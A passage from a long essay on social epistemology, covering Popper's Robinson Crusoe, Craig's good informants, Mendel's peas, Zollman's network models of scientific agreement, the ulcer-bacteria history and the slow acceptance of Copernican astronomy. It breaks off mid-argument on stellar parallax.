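Goldman and Kitcher accept that scientists depend on debate and collaboration, but they think justification comes from individual reasoning. A critic who points out a hidden assumption gives a scientist a new reason to doubt her conclusion, and she then has to judge whether the reason is a good one. A community accepts a claim when its members do. On this view, philosophers should study which social arrangements help individuals reach well-founded beliefs. In 1993 Kitcher proposed that, regardless of the community, a change of belief is rational if the process behind it succeeds at least as often as any other process that human beings have ever used.

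Individuals can do some of the critical work themselves. Potter describes a study of divorce by a feminist research team, which found that divorced mothers were better adjusted if they worked full time. The researchers welcomed this result but tested it as hard as they would have tested an unwelcome one. They found, without needing an outside critic to point it out, that mothers who had worked before the divorce did much better if they continued, while those who had stayed at home did worse if they took a job.

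Wray replies for Longino that other people are more than instruments for improving one's own beliefs. They maintain the practices that make inquiry possible, and people settle what counts as a reason through discussion. The divorce researchers, for example, had presumably learned from other scientists to be suspicious of welcome results. But this makes the scientific community an enabling condition, like the teacher who first explains Pythagoras's theorem. It does not follow that others had to criticise this particular finding before the researchers could know it.

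Longino makes a similar allowance for everyday knowledge. She thinks it has the same logical structure as science, but that common-sense assumptions have been in use so long that they no longer need the same scrutiny. The midwife can therefore know the time without submitting her reading to critics.

Semmelweis is a harder case for Longino. His theory had not survived criticism by a community that met her conditions, so she seems committed to saying that he did not yet know that handwashing saved lives. Goldman and Kitcher can say that he did know, because he had seen the deaths fall. Longino could reply that a fair community would have accepted his evidence, which met standards that his critics shared. But then a claim could count as knowledge before anyone had criticized it, which gives up the requirement that the criticism actually take place.

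## Whether a person cut off from others can know

Semmelweis had colleagues who could have examined his evidence, but in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper imagined a scientist with none. His Robinson Crusoe builds laboratories and observatories on his island, has unlimited time to use them, and writes many papers about his observations and experiments. He arrives at the same theories that scientists elsewhere accept. Popper held that Crusoe is still not doing science, because "there is nobody but himself to check his results" (quoted in Ethical Psychology, 2021).

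### What Popper's Crusoe lacks

Popper compared Crusoe with a clairvoyant who dreams up a book that a great scientist will write, word for word, years later. Popper called such a result "revealed science", because it is correct but did not come from scientific method. He conceded that Crusoe's work is much more like real science than the clairvoyant's. But he thought Crusoe's right answers were nearly as accidental, since nobody could correct Crusoe's prejudices or make him explain himself clearly. Jarvie (2023), in *Popper's Sociology of Science and Its Political Deficit*, goes further, saying that Crusoe's work would soon be no better than soothsaying, which is hard to believe if his eclipse predictions keep coming true.

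Crusoe's success was not an accident like the clairvoyant's, because he would often have changed his mind if his experiments had turned out differently. The clairvoyant would have dreamed the same book whatever experiments showed. If Crusoe's success had been an accident, he would not have known his theories on any account of knowledge.

Popper's best example of what Crusoe might miss is a timing error in astronomy. Astronomers used to time a star by listening to a clock and noting when the star crossed a wire in the telescope. In 1796 Nevil Maskelyne, the British Astronomer Royal, dismissed his assistant David Kinnebrook, who recorded the crossings about 0.8 seconds later than Maskelyne did. Friedrich Bessel later compared several astronomers and found that such differences were normal. Astronomers discovered the problem because their timings disagreed, but Crusoe has no one else's timings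 to compare with his own. He could build a machine with an artificial star that registers its own crossing, as astronomers later did, but first he would have to suspect that his timing was off. Until then, a delay of 0.8 seconds could put his estimate of the island's longitude out by about 370 metres at the equator, so he would still know roughly where he was.

Popper was arguing about the objectivity of science, which he thought came from the "friendly-hostile co-operation of many scientists". He later wrote that competing hypotheses "need advocates, they need a jury, and even a public" (quoted in Critical Rationalism's *Popper's Institutional Turn*, 2017). Crusoe can think of two rival theories, but he will probably not argue equally hard for both. This is a good reason to call science a collective activity, but it does not settle what Crusoe knows, because he may know something without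 taking part in that activity. Popper also could not say that other people supply the justification Crusoe lacks, because he thought no amount of testing justifies a theory.

Popper also described a different Crusoe, marooned in early childhood, who might cope cleverly with many situations but "would invent neither language nor the art of argumentation". Jarvie takes this as evidence that science is necessarily collective. But the example, like Fricker's point about language, concerns only an enabling condition, which the adult Crusoe had met before he reached the island.

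### Trees, sums and theories

What an isolated person can know may depend on the subject. Crusoe sees a tree. He remembers burying his axe beside the spring, and he works out that 17 baskets of 24 yams hold 408. After years of experiments, he also comes to believe that organisms too small to see cause his fevers.

Reductionists and non-reductionists can both say that Crusoe knows all of these things if his evidence is good enough. Hardwig's example of the physicists shows that one person could not gather the evidence for some theories in a lifetime, but Popper's Crusoe has unlimited time.

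Longino can accept that Crusoe knows about the tree, and presumably about the axe and the yams, because he learned the common-sense assumptions behind this knowledge from a community that had used them for centuries. She would not count his theory of fevers as knowledge until other people had criticised it. Inferring invisible organisms from fevers depends on assumptions he may never have noticed, such as that his instruments do not create the specks he sees through them.

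Kusch seems committed to saying that Crusoe knows none of it, since nobody on the island can grant him the status. But in a remark Koons quotes, Kusch says that the people who call a belief rational must belong to a community, and does not say that the believer must. People at home could then credit Crusoe with knowledge by their own standards. Kripke similarly suggested that when we think of Crusoe as following a rule, we take him into our community. Letting people at home credit Crusoe makes Kusch's view less strange, but it makes Crusoe's knowledge depend on people he may never meet again. If they all died, he would apparently stop knowing where his axe was, although he could still walk straight to it.

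Animals raise the same difficulty. Hilary Kornblith argues that knowledge is a natural kind, like water, and that scientists who study animal behaviour refer to it when they explain how a species survives. A squirrel survives the winter partly because it knows where it buried its nuts, and it can know this without other squirrels agreeing. Tammo Lossau's *Knowledge as a Social Kind* (2023), a different paper from De Brasi's, reports two objections. True beliefs may not generally help animals survive, and some other category may predict their behaviour better than knowledge does. Even so, anyone who denies that Crusoe can know where his axe is must also deny that the squirrel can know where its nuts are.

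Some of an isolated person's beliefs are also easier to check than others. Crusoe can check his sum by subtracting 3 × 24 from 20 × 24, or by counting the yams. He can test his memory of the axe by digging. His theory of fevers is harder to test, because the experiment he designs to check it may rely on the same mistaken assumption as the experiment that suggested it.

### How much another checker adds

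Working alone, Crusoe misses errors that an independent checker might catch. Suppose he produces 1,000 results, of which 100 are wrong. If he checks them himself and discards 30 per cent of the wrong results but no correct ones, 970 results remain, of which 70 (about 7 per cent) are wrong. If an independent checker caught 80 per cent of the errors instead, 920 results would remain, of which 20 (about 2 per cent) would be wrong.

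Crusoe catches few errors because, like the castaway with the tide mark, he tends to repeat them. But if he used five different methods, and each caught 30 per cent of the errors the earlier ones had missed, about 17 of the original 100 errors would remain, and he would do slightly better than the independent checker.

The disadvantage of working alone grows when one conclusion depends on many others. If a theory needs 20 of these results to be right, and errors are independent, Crusoe has about a 22 per cent chance of getting them all right after checking each once himself, and about a 64 per cent chance with the independent checker. Isolation therefore harms theoretical science much more than it harms knowledge of trees.

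But this difference in reliability does not show that isolation rules out knowledge. A more careful castaway might make only 20 errors in 1,000 results and catch 30 per cent of them. About 1.4 per cent of his surviving results would be wrong, which is better than the first Crusoe managed even with the independent checker. If an error rate of 2 per cent is low enough for knowledge, the careful castaway can have knowledge without any help. If 7 per cent is too high, the first Crusoe lacks knowledge because he makes too many mistakes. A colleague could have helped him gain it, but only by catching enough of those mistakes.

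A follower of Popper might reply that Crusoe cannot tell whether he is the careful castaway or the careless one. He can get some idea, though, by counting how many of his predictions come true. This test is imperfect, because a theory can predict well and still be wrong about causes, but a whole community faces the same problem.

Other people can also make things worse. Oeconomist's *Against an Argument for Science as Instrinsically Social* points out that two people who each reason scientifically when alone may stop doing so together, and that pressure to conform can protect shared assumptions from scrutiny. The calculation leaves this out because it assumes that the checker never rejects a correct result. If the independent checker instead wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the correct results, it throws out 90 that Crusoe would have kept, along with 80 wrong ones, so more than half of the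 rejected results are correct.

### Craig on good informants

Edward Craig took a different approach in *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), asking why people would have come to need a concept of knowledge. He imagined a small community of people who can talk and are willing to help each other, but do not yet have the concept. Fred is up a tree and can see whether a tiger is coming. Mabel is in a cave, so she needs to pick out someone who will tell her the truth about the tiger. Craig thought the concept of knowledge arose to meet that need. A good informant has a true belief and also some feature, such as being up a tree, that lets the inquirer recognise him as likely to be right.

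Craig distinguished informants from sources of information. If Fred turns pale and clings to his branch, Mabel can infer that there is a tiger, but she is using him much as she would use a barking dog. When he tells her about the tiger, he understands what she wants to find out and is helping her. Craig tied the concept of knowledge to informants, and used this to explain why knowledge requires belief. In Lackey's example, a teacher named Stella passes on a theory of evolution that she does not believe, so she would apparently be only a source of information about it.

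Craig applied the distinction to Goldman's well-known example, in which a driver sees a real barn in a district full of papier-mâché imitations. Some philosophers say that the driver knows it is a barn if the alternative is a house, but not if the alternatives include an imitation. Craig denied that this is genuine knowledge. Someone who already knew that the building was not an imitation could learn from the driver's report that it was a barn, but the driver would be only a potential source of information.

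Even if people developed the concept of knowledge for choosing informants, it may still apply to Crusoe, who has nobody to inform, because where a concept came from does not settle what it applies to. People developed units of weight largely for trade, but a boulder on an island nobody has visited has a weight in kilograms. Other concepts with social origins do require other people. For example, nobody can be a creditor unless somebody owes them something. To find out which sort of concept knowledge is, we have to look at what it requires now.

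Being a good informant seems to require only that one could inform somebody. Crusoe could tell a visiting crew where to find fresh water, and he had that ability before any ship arrived. Craig thought that the concept of knowledge gradually became less tied to any particular inquirer's needs. People want information that they can use later or pass on to others, so they come to care whether someone is right even when they have no question to ask yet. The Crusoe marooned in childhood is a harder case for Craig. He has no language, so a visiting crew could follow him to the spring but could not ask him where it was. That would make him a source of information rather than an informant, although he finds the spring as easily as the other Crusoe does.

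Lossau extends Craig's story so that even a solitary person has some use for the concept of knowledge. Someone whose train leaves in two minutes will act on a stranger's guess about the platform, but someone with ten minutes will check the timetable. A person who judged information only by the needs of the moment would have to judge it again before the next decision. It is more efficient to mark some information as reliable and store it. Crusoe could do this in his diary by underlining what he has established and putting a question mark beside what he only suspects.

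Lossau thinks that knowledge is a social kind, like money. People's attitudes determine whether money exists at all, but whether a particular banknote is money depends on whether an authorised institution produced it. Crusoe's belief could likewise meet a community's standard for knowledge without anyone hearing of it, just as a position can be checkmate even if two beginners fail to notice.

Koons also starts from the purpose of calling something knowledge, but he concludes that every claim to knowledge has the form "We know that *p*", never "I know that *p*". If Crusoe writes in his diary that he knows where the spring is, he does not seem to be speaking for anyone else. Koons can say that Crusoe implies everyone ought to accept his claim. But Crusoe may be right about that and still be the only person who knows where the spring is.

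### Mendel's peas

For more than thirty years, hardly anyone took up Gregor Mendel's results. Mendel, a friar in Brno, crossed pea plants that had round seeds with others that had wrinkled seeds. The hybrid seeds were all round, but in the next generation he counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, a ratio of almost exactly three to one. He explained this by supposing that each plant inherits one factor for seed shape from each parent. If R stands for the round factor and r for the wrinkled one, two hybrids produce RR, Rr, rR and rr equally often. One R is enough to make a seed round, so three quarters of the seeds are round.

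Mendel could test a further prediction of this explanation without anyone's help. A third of the round seeds should be RR and so grow into plants that produce only round seeds. He raised 565 plants from round seeds. About 188 of them should have produced only round seeds, and 193 did. He found similar patterns in six other traits.

Mendel published his results in 1866. He wrote to the botanist Carl Nägeli, who was not persuaded. Mendel went on to study hawkweeds, in which Nägeli was an expert, but they did not follow the pattern he had published. Neither man knew that hawkweeds often form seeds without fertilisation. In 1900, sixteen years after Mendel died, Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns each reported the same ratios and drew attention to his paper.

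On the traditional analysis, Mendel very probably knew in 1866 that these pea traits followed his ratios. If knowledge is a status that others grant, he seems to have acquired it after his death. Kusch could say that people today, by their own standards, credit Mendel with having known it. But the evidence that leads them to do so was already in Mendel's notebooks. Longino seems committed to saying that Mendel, like Semmelweis, did not yet know.

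When Mendel's ratios became public knowledge is a separate question. His case closely resembles Bird's example of Dr N., whose published discovery everyone forgets, and Bird and Koons would presumably say that the ratios belonged to scientific knowledge from 1866. Niiniluoto's definition implies that they became scientific knowledge only when biologists accepted them, after 1900. The later date fits better with how biologists behaved, since until then they went on treating the laws of inheritance as an open problem.

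In 1936 the statistician Ronald Fisher found a problem that Mendel had not reported. He calculated that Mendel's figures fit the predictions so closely that chance would produce as good a match only about seven times in 100,000. Fisher suspected that an assistant had adjusted some of the counts to please Mendel. If so, Mendel's evidence was weaker than he thought, although the ratios were right. Mendel also did not know how widely the ratios applied. His hawkweeds gave him good reason to doubt that they held for all plants, but not to doubt what he had found in peas.

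## How agreement forms in a scientific community

Biologists accepted Mendel's ratios after 1900 partly because de Vries and Correns had found the same pattern in their own plants. But people can also come to agree by listening to one another, without anyone learning anything new about the world. Simple mathematical models of how opinions spread help show which ways of reaching agreement tend to lead to the truth.

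### Averaging opinions

The statistician Morris DeGroot described one such model in 1974, and the philosophers Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner later defended it as a rational way to reach consensus. Each person gives a weight to everyone's opinion, including her own, with the weights adding up to one. She then replaces her opinion with the weighted average, and everybody repeats the process.

Suppose A thinks the probability that a new drug works is 0.9, and B thinks it is 0.3. A gives her own opinion a weight of 0.75 and B's a weight of 0.25, while B weights both equally. After one round their opinions are:

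- A: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75
- B: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6

After another round they are at about 0.71 and 0.68. The gap shrinks to a quarter of its size with each round, and both end up at 0.7. A's starting opinion counts twice as much as B's in the result because B gives A twice the weight that A gives B. If A had also weighted both equally, they would have agreed on 0.6.

Nobody has tested the drug in the meantime. Lehrer and Wagner would say that the weights contain information, since they reflect how reliable each person thinks the others are. Someone who respects a colleague's judgement but refuses to move towards it is treating it as worthless. This is a good argument if A really is the better judge, but A may just be more stubborn.

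Averaging opinions can also waste evidence. In the earlier snow example, someone who heard only one resident report snow would put the probability at 0.09. If two such people, who each heard a different resident, average their opinions, they will stay at 0.09, although their combined evidence makes it 0.91. Averaging works better for measurements. If A and B measured the same length independently and equally well, even an average that counted A twice would usually be closer to the truth than either measurement alone.

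In larger groups, people who keep averaging their opinions with others' count the same opinions over and over. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, explains that this gives too much influence to those with the most connections, unless they are also the most reliable. Two experiments with human subjects found this bias towards the first guesses of well-connected people. If people ignore any opinion too far from their own, the group can also fail to reach consensus and split into camps that never merge.

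### Following earlier verdicts

People often know what others have decided but not why. Suppose a bag contains either two red marbles for every blue one, or two blue for every red. People take turns to draw a marble, look at it privately, put it back and announce which colour they think is more common. If the first two say "red", the third should say "red" even if she draws a blue marble, because two red marbles outweigh one blue. The fourth person realises that she would have said "red" whatever she drew, so he learns nothing from her answer and, like her, says "red" whatever he draws. Economists call this an information cascade.

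If people go by their own marble whenever their evidence is evenly balanced, a large group will settle on the wrong colour one time in five, however many more people join. If a hundred people showed each other their marbles instead, the majority colour would almost always be right. Everyone in the cascade reasons well, but most of the evidence never reaches the group. According to Zollman, groups in experiments largely fail to use all the information they have. Some people go by their own draw instead of following the crowd, which gives those after them new evidence.

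Scientists can avoid this trap by publishing their data as well as their conclusions. But in Zollman's best-known model, a community can settle on an error even when its members share all their data.

### Zollman's networks

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Zollman adapted a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. A group of medical researchers can use an old treatment, whose success rate everyone knows, or a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. In fact it is better. The model then works as follows:

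1. Each researcher starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the new treatment is better.
2. Those above 0.5 use the new treatment, and the rest use the old one.
3. Each researcher sees her own results and those of her neighbours in the network.
4. Each revises her belief by Bayes's theorem. Results from the old treatment change nobody's mind, since everyone already knows how well it works.
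5. The researchers repeat these steps until all of them have given up the new treatment, or all are more than 99.99 per cent sure that it is better.

Zollman gives an example with four researchers, A, B, C and D, who initially put the probability that a new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Only C and D try it. Both get a discouraging result, which has a 40 per cent chance of occurring if the treatment is better and a 60 per cent chance if it is worse. If all four see both results, their probabilities fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. All are now below 0.5, so nobody uses the new treatment again. If the treatment is in fact better, nobody will discover the mistake. The chance of two such results in that case is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent.

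Now suppose the four form a ring in the order A, C, B, D, and see only their neighbours' results. C and D are no longer neighbours, so D does not hear of C's bad luck. Her belief falls only to about 0.56, and she tries the new treatment again. She has a 60 per cent chance of an encouraging result, which A and B would also see.

Zollman ran computer simulations of three kinds of network, 10,000 times for each size of group. In the cycle, the researchers form a ring and each sees the results of two neighbours. In the wheel, one researcher also exchanges results with everybody else. In the complete network, everyone sees everyone's results. Researchers in the cycle found the better treatment most often, followed by those in the wheel and then those in the complete network. The complete network was the fastest and the cycle the slowest.

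He also tested every possible network of three to six people. Networks with fewer links were generally more reliable but slower. The six-person networks all succeeded between about 80 and 90 per cent of the time. After disappointing results, four times as many people changed treatment in the complete six-person network as in the most reliable one. How unevenly the links were distributed made no difference, so the wheel does worse than the cycle because it has more links, not because one person is at the centre.

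An error becomes permanent in this model because the researchers stop collecting evidence about a treatment once they all think it is worse. In many sciences, however, evidence keeps coming whatever researchers believe. For example, astronomers who share a false theory of comets will still see the next comet. The risk of permanent error is greatest where evidence about an idea comes only from people who take it seriously enough to work on it.

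### How often fewer links help

Zollman's original simulations compared a treatment that works 50 per cent of the time with one that works 50.1 per cent of the time. In about 46 per cent of batches of 1,000 patients, the better treatment would work for fewer than 500. An ordinary clinical trial with two equal groups would need nearly eight million patients to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

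*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested other settings. In a group of ten, the cycle's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better treatment worked 51 per cent of the time, and vanished at 52.5 per cent. It also shrank when researchers collected more data per round or the group was larger. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the cycle reached the right answer in every run and the complete network in 99.12 per cent of runs, but the cycle took 1,977 rounds on average and the complete network took 20.

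In a large group, the cycle took almost a hundred times as long and prevented fewer than one error in a hundred. Rosenstock and colleagues never found the complete network more reliable in this model, but in most settings they could detect no difference. They conclude that limiting communication helps only when learning is hard because the options are similar, the group is small and there is little data.

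Researchers also need each other's data most in these situations. Rosenstock and colleagues therefore recommend other remedies, such as requiring more data before anyone drops a theory, or having some researchers keep investigating both options. This seems right, because D could have seen C's result and still decided that two small studies were not enough reason to give up on the theory.

Later work has compared these remedies. Wu and O'Connor (2021) point out that mechanisms for keeping scientists working on different ideas can also delay agreement on a good one. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, compared network density with four other factors, including the size of the community and the strength of people's initial beliefs. They found that reducing communication is only one way to improve accuracy, and that gains in accuracy often require a lot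 of resources. In his own survey, Zollman now lists sparse networks alongside several other ways of preserving diversity, and warns that many of them have serious drawbacks. He also cites experiments in which groups solved difficult search problems better when they shared less information.

*The duality of connectivity*, a statistical study of collaboration networks, found that disruptive innovations were most common at moderate levels of connection. This evidence from working scientists is harder to interpret because a disruptive result isn't necessarily correct.

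### Sharing predictions and sharing theories

In Zollman's model, researchers choose between two treatments, but scientists also disagree about what explains their results. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) models agents who keep two theories in mind at once. Its example is the phlogiston and oxygen theories of burning. A burning substance should get lighter if it releases phlogiston and heavier if it takes in oxygen. Each agent supports each theory to some degree and has beliefs about what the measurements would be if that theory were true.

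In one simulation, sixteen agents first saw substances lose mass and came to favour phlogiston. When the substances began to gain mass, the agents went through a period of uncertainty, because they still gave weight to the earlier evidence, and then came to favour oxygen instead.

In another, eight agents measured only the gas absorbed and eight measured only the change in mass. When the two groups shared only their beliefs about measurements under each theory, the gas group favoured phlogiston and the mass group favoured oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen.

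This differs from the marble example, where people went wrong by following each other's verdicts, because the mass group had decisive evidence that the gas group lacked. In the marble example, the verdicts after the first few contained no new evidence. The agents share support by a form of averaging, so presumably they would also have spread an error if the mass group's instruments had been faulty.

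Researchers have begun to run similar tests with groups of language models. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), the groups mostly reached consensus or ended up on one side of an issue, whichever network connected them. The experiment could not separate the effects of different network features, so structure may still matter.

### Credit and the division of labour

A community may benefit from having people work on a theory that almost everyone thinks is false. Kitcher pointed out in 1990 that if all scientists pursued the most promising approach and it failed, nobody would be working on an alternative. He and the philosopher Michael Strevens argued that the desire for credit helps keep scientists from all choosing the same approach. Under the priority rule, the first person to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit, which gives scientists a reason to avoid crowded fields.

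Suppose ten researchers are looking for the cause of a disease. There is a 70 per cent chance that it is a virus and a 30 per cent chance that it is a toxin. Each person working on the correct hypothesis has an independent 50 per cent chance of proving it, and the first to do so takes all the credit. If all ten look for a virus, the community has about a 70 per cent chance of success, and each researcher has about a 7 per cent chance of the credit. The first to switch to the toxin has a 15 per cent chance of the credit. Others will follow until three people are working on the toxin, when nobody can gain by switching. The community's chance of success is then about 96 per cent. The best it could do is about 97 per cent, with four people on the toxin.

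All ten can still believe that the cause is probably a virus. Zollman considers it a drawback that some of them, hoping for a reward, pursue a theory they think is wrong. In his sparse networks, by contrast, people always pursue the option they think best. But researchers can honestly test a hypothesis they don't believe, just as a doctor may order a test for an unlikely disease.

The desire for credit is more worrying when a false claim can earn it. The philosopher David Hull thought fear of losing their reputations would keep scientists honest, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this works only if they expect to be caught. Andrew Wakefield's 1998 claim that a vaccine was linked to autism stood for 12 years before others exposed it.

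Kitcher's and Strevens's models are better at explaining how a community can keep pursuing several ideas than how it comes to agree. In both models, everyone can see when someone has succeeded, but doctors who studied stomach ulcers took years to agree that anyone had succeeded.

### Ulcers and bacteria

Peptic ulcers are sores in the lining of the stomach or the upper intestine. On the usual account, doctors in the first half of the twentieth century had two rival explanations, excess acid and bacteria. In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, examined 1,180 people and reported finding no bacteria in the stomach lining. His method was unsuitable for detecting the spiral bacteria that cause most ulcers, but other doctors believed him and stopped looking. Zollman used the case to illustrate how one misleading result can spread too widely.

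In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed bacteria in samples of stomach tissue. He and Barry Marshall then found them in nearly all the ulcer patients they examined. Their colleagues were sceptical, with some reason. The bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, infects about half of humanity, according to *The Discovery of The Bacterium Behind 5% of All Cancers*, an interview with Marshall. Most infected people never get an ulcer. The bacteria might also have been living in tissue that something else had damaged.

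In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria and became ill with an inflamed stomach. This showed that the bacteria could infect a healthy person, but he did not develop an ulcer. Treatment trials provided better evidence. Drugs that reduced acid could heal ulcers, but the ulcers usually came back when patients stopped taking them. In a trial published in 1993, all the patients took an acid-reducing drug and half also took antibiotics. Within a year, ulcers had returned in 8 per cent of those who took antibiotics and 86 per cent of the others. In 1994 a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients who had the infection. But Tanenbaum (2005) writes in *Delayed Gratification* that decades passed between the discovery and most doctors prescribing antibiotics.

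Doctors therefore had good evidence for the view they finally agreed on. It is more doubtful that Palmer's study explains the long delay. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) searched 162 English-language papers published from 1943 to 1953 on the causes of ulcers. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and three of those just listed them among other factors. The word "acid", or a word containing it, appeared in 145. Most researchers had apparently lost interest in bacteria before Palmer published his study.

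Radomski and colleagues suggest several reasons. Earlier scientists had blamed the wrong bacteria, and others could not reproduce their results. Surgeons had found that cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion seemed to treat ulcers. Many doctors also blamed stress, especially after ulcers became common among soldiers in the Second World War. Many researchers thought that ulcers had several causes, so they were not simply choosing between acid and bacteria.

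The search covered only papers in English from one database, which is incomplete for the 1940s. But if the bacterial theory had still been popular, it should have turned up in more than four papers.

The case therefore fits only part of Zollman's explanation. As in his model, once researchers had rejected bacteria as a cause of ulcers, few of them did the work that could have shown they were wrong. But several scientists still reported bacteria in the stomach in the 1940s and 1950s, and most of them decided that the bacteria were harmless or had arrived after the ulcer. In Zollman's model, everyone who sees a result interprets it the same way, so the model cannot represent this kind of mistake.

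Radomski and colleagues also doubt that historians will easily find a better example, because more people can notice a study's flaw when it is widely read, and some scientists usually go on defending a good theory that their colleagues reject too early. Zollman could reply that the misleading results came earlier, when scientists failed to reproduce the first experiments on bacteria and ulcers. To show that too much communication was to blame, historians would have to find out how news of those failures spread and whether researchers who had not heard it kept looking for bacteria.

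## The slow acceptance of heliocentrism, 1543 to 1838

Astronomers took more than a century to agree that the Earth moves, much longer than the decades doctors took to agree about ulcers. Nicolaus Copernicus, a Polish church official, argued in 1543 that the Earth turns daily on its axis and circles the Sun once a year. *The Case Against Copernicus* (Danielson and Graney, 2014) counts no more than a dozen serious astronomers who accepted this by 1600. Most probably accepted it by about 1700. The Earth's motion should also make the stars appear to shift position over the year, but nobody convincingly measured this shift until 1838. For much of this time, opponents had good scientific arguments.

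### What Copernicus explained

The planets usually drift eastward against the stars, but every so often each one moves backwards for a few weeks or months. Ptolemy, who worked in Alexandria in the second century, accounted for this by proposing that each planet moved on a small circle, called an epicycle, whose centre travelled round the Earth on a larger one. His predictions were fairly good, but he had to tie each planet's motion to the Sun's and could not explain why.

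In Copernicus's theory, the backward motion is an illusion. The Earth overtakes the slower outer planets, which then seem to move backwards, as a slow car does to someone passing it. The Earth overtakes Mars when Mars is opposite the Sun in the sky, so Mars seems to move backwards when it is closest and brightest. The theory also explains why Ptolemy needed a bigger epicycle for Mars than for Jupiter, and a bigger one for Jupiter than for Saturn. Each epicycle represents the Earth's orbit, which looks smaller from further away.

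Astronomers could also calculate each planet's period and distance. Mars returns to its place opposite the Sun about every 780 days, and the Earth takes 365.25 days to circle the Sun. If Mars takes T days, then:

1/T = 1/365.25 − 1/780, so T ≈ 687

Venus never appears more than about 46 degrees from the Sun, so the radius of its orbit must be about sin 46°, or 0.72, of the Earth's. *Modeling the History of Astronomy* (2013) explains that observations fix the relative sizes of all the orbits, and therefore the order of the planets. The further a planet is from the Sun, the longer it takes to go round, from 88 days for Mercury to 30 years for Saturn.

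Copernicus also got a good deal wrong. He thought heavenly motions had to be steady and circular, and that spheres carried the planets round. Real orbits are slightly oval, and planets speed up as they approach the Sun, so he needed small epicycles of his own, on circles that were not centred on the Sun. He measured the planets' motions from an empty point near the Sun instead of from the Sun. He could not explain what would keep something as heavy as the Earth moving. Westman (2012), a historian of science, adds that Copernicus had no proof that ruled out every alternative, so he could only weigh probabilities, and two people could weigh the same evidence differently.

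### The first Copernicans

Westman listed ten people who believed before 1600 that the Earth really moved. *Copernicus' First Friends* (Tredwell and Barker, 2004) describes the reasons nine of them had, leaving out only Thomas Harriot, an Englishman who did not publish his astronomy. The nine were the German-speaking astronomers Georg Joachim Rheticus, Michael Maestlin, Christoph Rothmann and Johannes Kepler, the English mathematician Thomas Digges, the Flemish mathematician Simon Stevin, the Spanish friar Diego de Zúñiga, and two Italians, Giordano Bruno and Galileo Galilei.

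Most of the mathematicians on the list admired how much the theory explained. Rheticus, who visited Copernicus in 1539 and published the first account of his ideas the next year, was impressed that the Earth's motion accounted for irregularities in all the planets. Rothmann argued that Copernicus had explained the planets' backward motions, whereas Ptolemy had only described them. Digges thought that a theory with such accurate results must be based on the true causes. Stevin found it odd that the sphere of the stars, the largest of all, should also be the fastest. Maestlin calculated that if the heavens turned daily, a star would have to travel 1,200 German miles, or roughly 9,000 kilometres, every second.

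Other reasons for accepting heliocentrism were worse. Maestlin found that the comet of 1577 would have had to pass through the spheres that carried Ptolemy's planets but fitted into a gap between two of Copernicus's spheres, and no such spheres exist. Zúñiga cited better predictions of the planets' positions, but astronomers could get those from Copernicus's mathematics without accepting that the Earth moved. Bruno thought that cold bodies such as the Earth must circle hot ones to receive their warmth, and at one time he placed the Earth and the Moon on the same small circle around an empty point. Kepler argued in 1596 that God had spaced the planets by fitting the five regular solids, such as the cube, between their spheres. This was supposed to explain why there were exactly six planets, but William Herschel found a seventh in 1781.

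Some of the ten did not stay convinced. Zúñiga argued against the theory in a later book, Rothmann apparently gave it up around 1590, and Rheticus never wrote in its defence again.

Many other astronomers used Copernicus's mathematics without believing that the Earth moves. At the University of Wittenberg, Erasmus Reinhold calculated his *Prutenic Tables* (1551) from Copernicus's models. *Visual and Verbal Commentaries in Renaissance Astronomy* (Omodeo and Tupikova, 2018) reports that most people who calculated new tables in the sixteenth century relied on Reinhold's. Reinhold liked some of Copernicus's technical improvements but never argued for a moving Earth. His mentor, the Lutheran reformer Philip Melanchthon, thought that physics and the Bible both ruled it out. The theologian Andreas Osiander had encouraged this use of the mathematics by adding an unsigned preface to Copernicus's book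 that treated the theory as a device for calculation.

Reinhold built his most important work on Copernicus's models without accepting their implication that the Earth moves. Historians once mistook astronomers like him for believers in heliocentrism. His case is awkward for Fuller's idea that knowledge is ultimately a matter of credibility with colleagues.

### Tycho's rival system

Tycho Brahe, a Danish nobleman, ran the best observatory in Europe. He could measure a star's position to about one arcminute, or about a thirtieth of the Moon's apparent width. *Astrometric accuracy during the past 2000 years* (2017) estimates that his predecessors' errors were about 20 times as large. In 1588 he proposed a system in which the Sun, the Moon and the stars circle the Earth, while the other planets circle the Sun.

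For the Sun, Moon and planets, Tycho's system is Copernicus's system described from the Earth. A train passenger can likewise treat the train as still and the stations as moving, and the distance to each station will be the same at every moment. Observations of where the planets appeared therefore could not favour either system. With Tycho's system, astronomers also did not have to explain what moved the Earth, which he called a "hulking, lazy body, unfit for motion".

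In 1610 Galileo saw through a telescope that Venus has phases like the Moon's. It looked small and nearly full when it was far away, and large and crescent-shaped when it was close. In Ptolemy's system, Venus always stays nearer to us than the Sun is, so it could never look nearly full. Galileo had shown that Venus circles the Sun, but it does so in Tycho's system too. He also discovered four moons circling Jupiter, which showed that not everything circles the Earth, but Tycho had already accepted that. In his *Dialogue Concerning the Two Chief World Systems* (1632), Galileo compared Copernicus's system with Ptolemy's and ignored Tycho's, which was by then a more serious rival than Ptolemy's.

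### The size of the stars

If the Earth circles the Sun, the stars should seem to shift slightly during the year. Nobody could detect this shift, called annual parallax. Copernicus answered that the stars were too far away for it to be visible. Tycho replied, in a 1589 letter to Rothmann, that the stars would then have to be absurdly large.

Suppose a star has diameter D and lies at distance d, and the Earth's orbit has diameter E. For such small angles:

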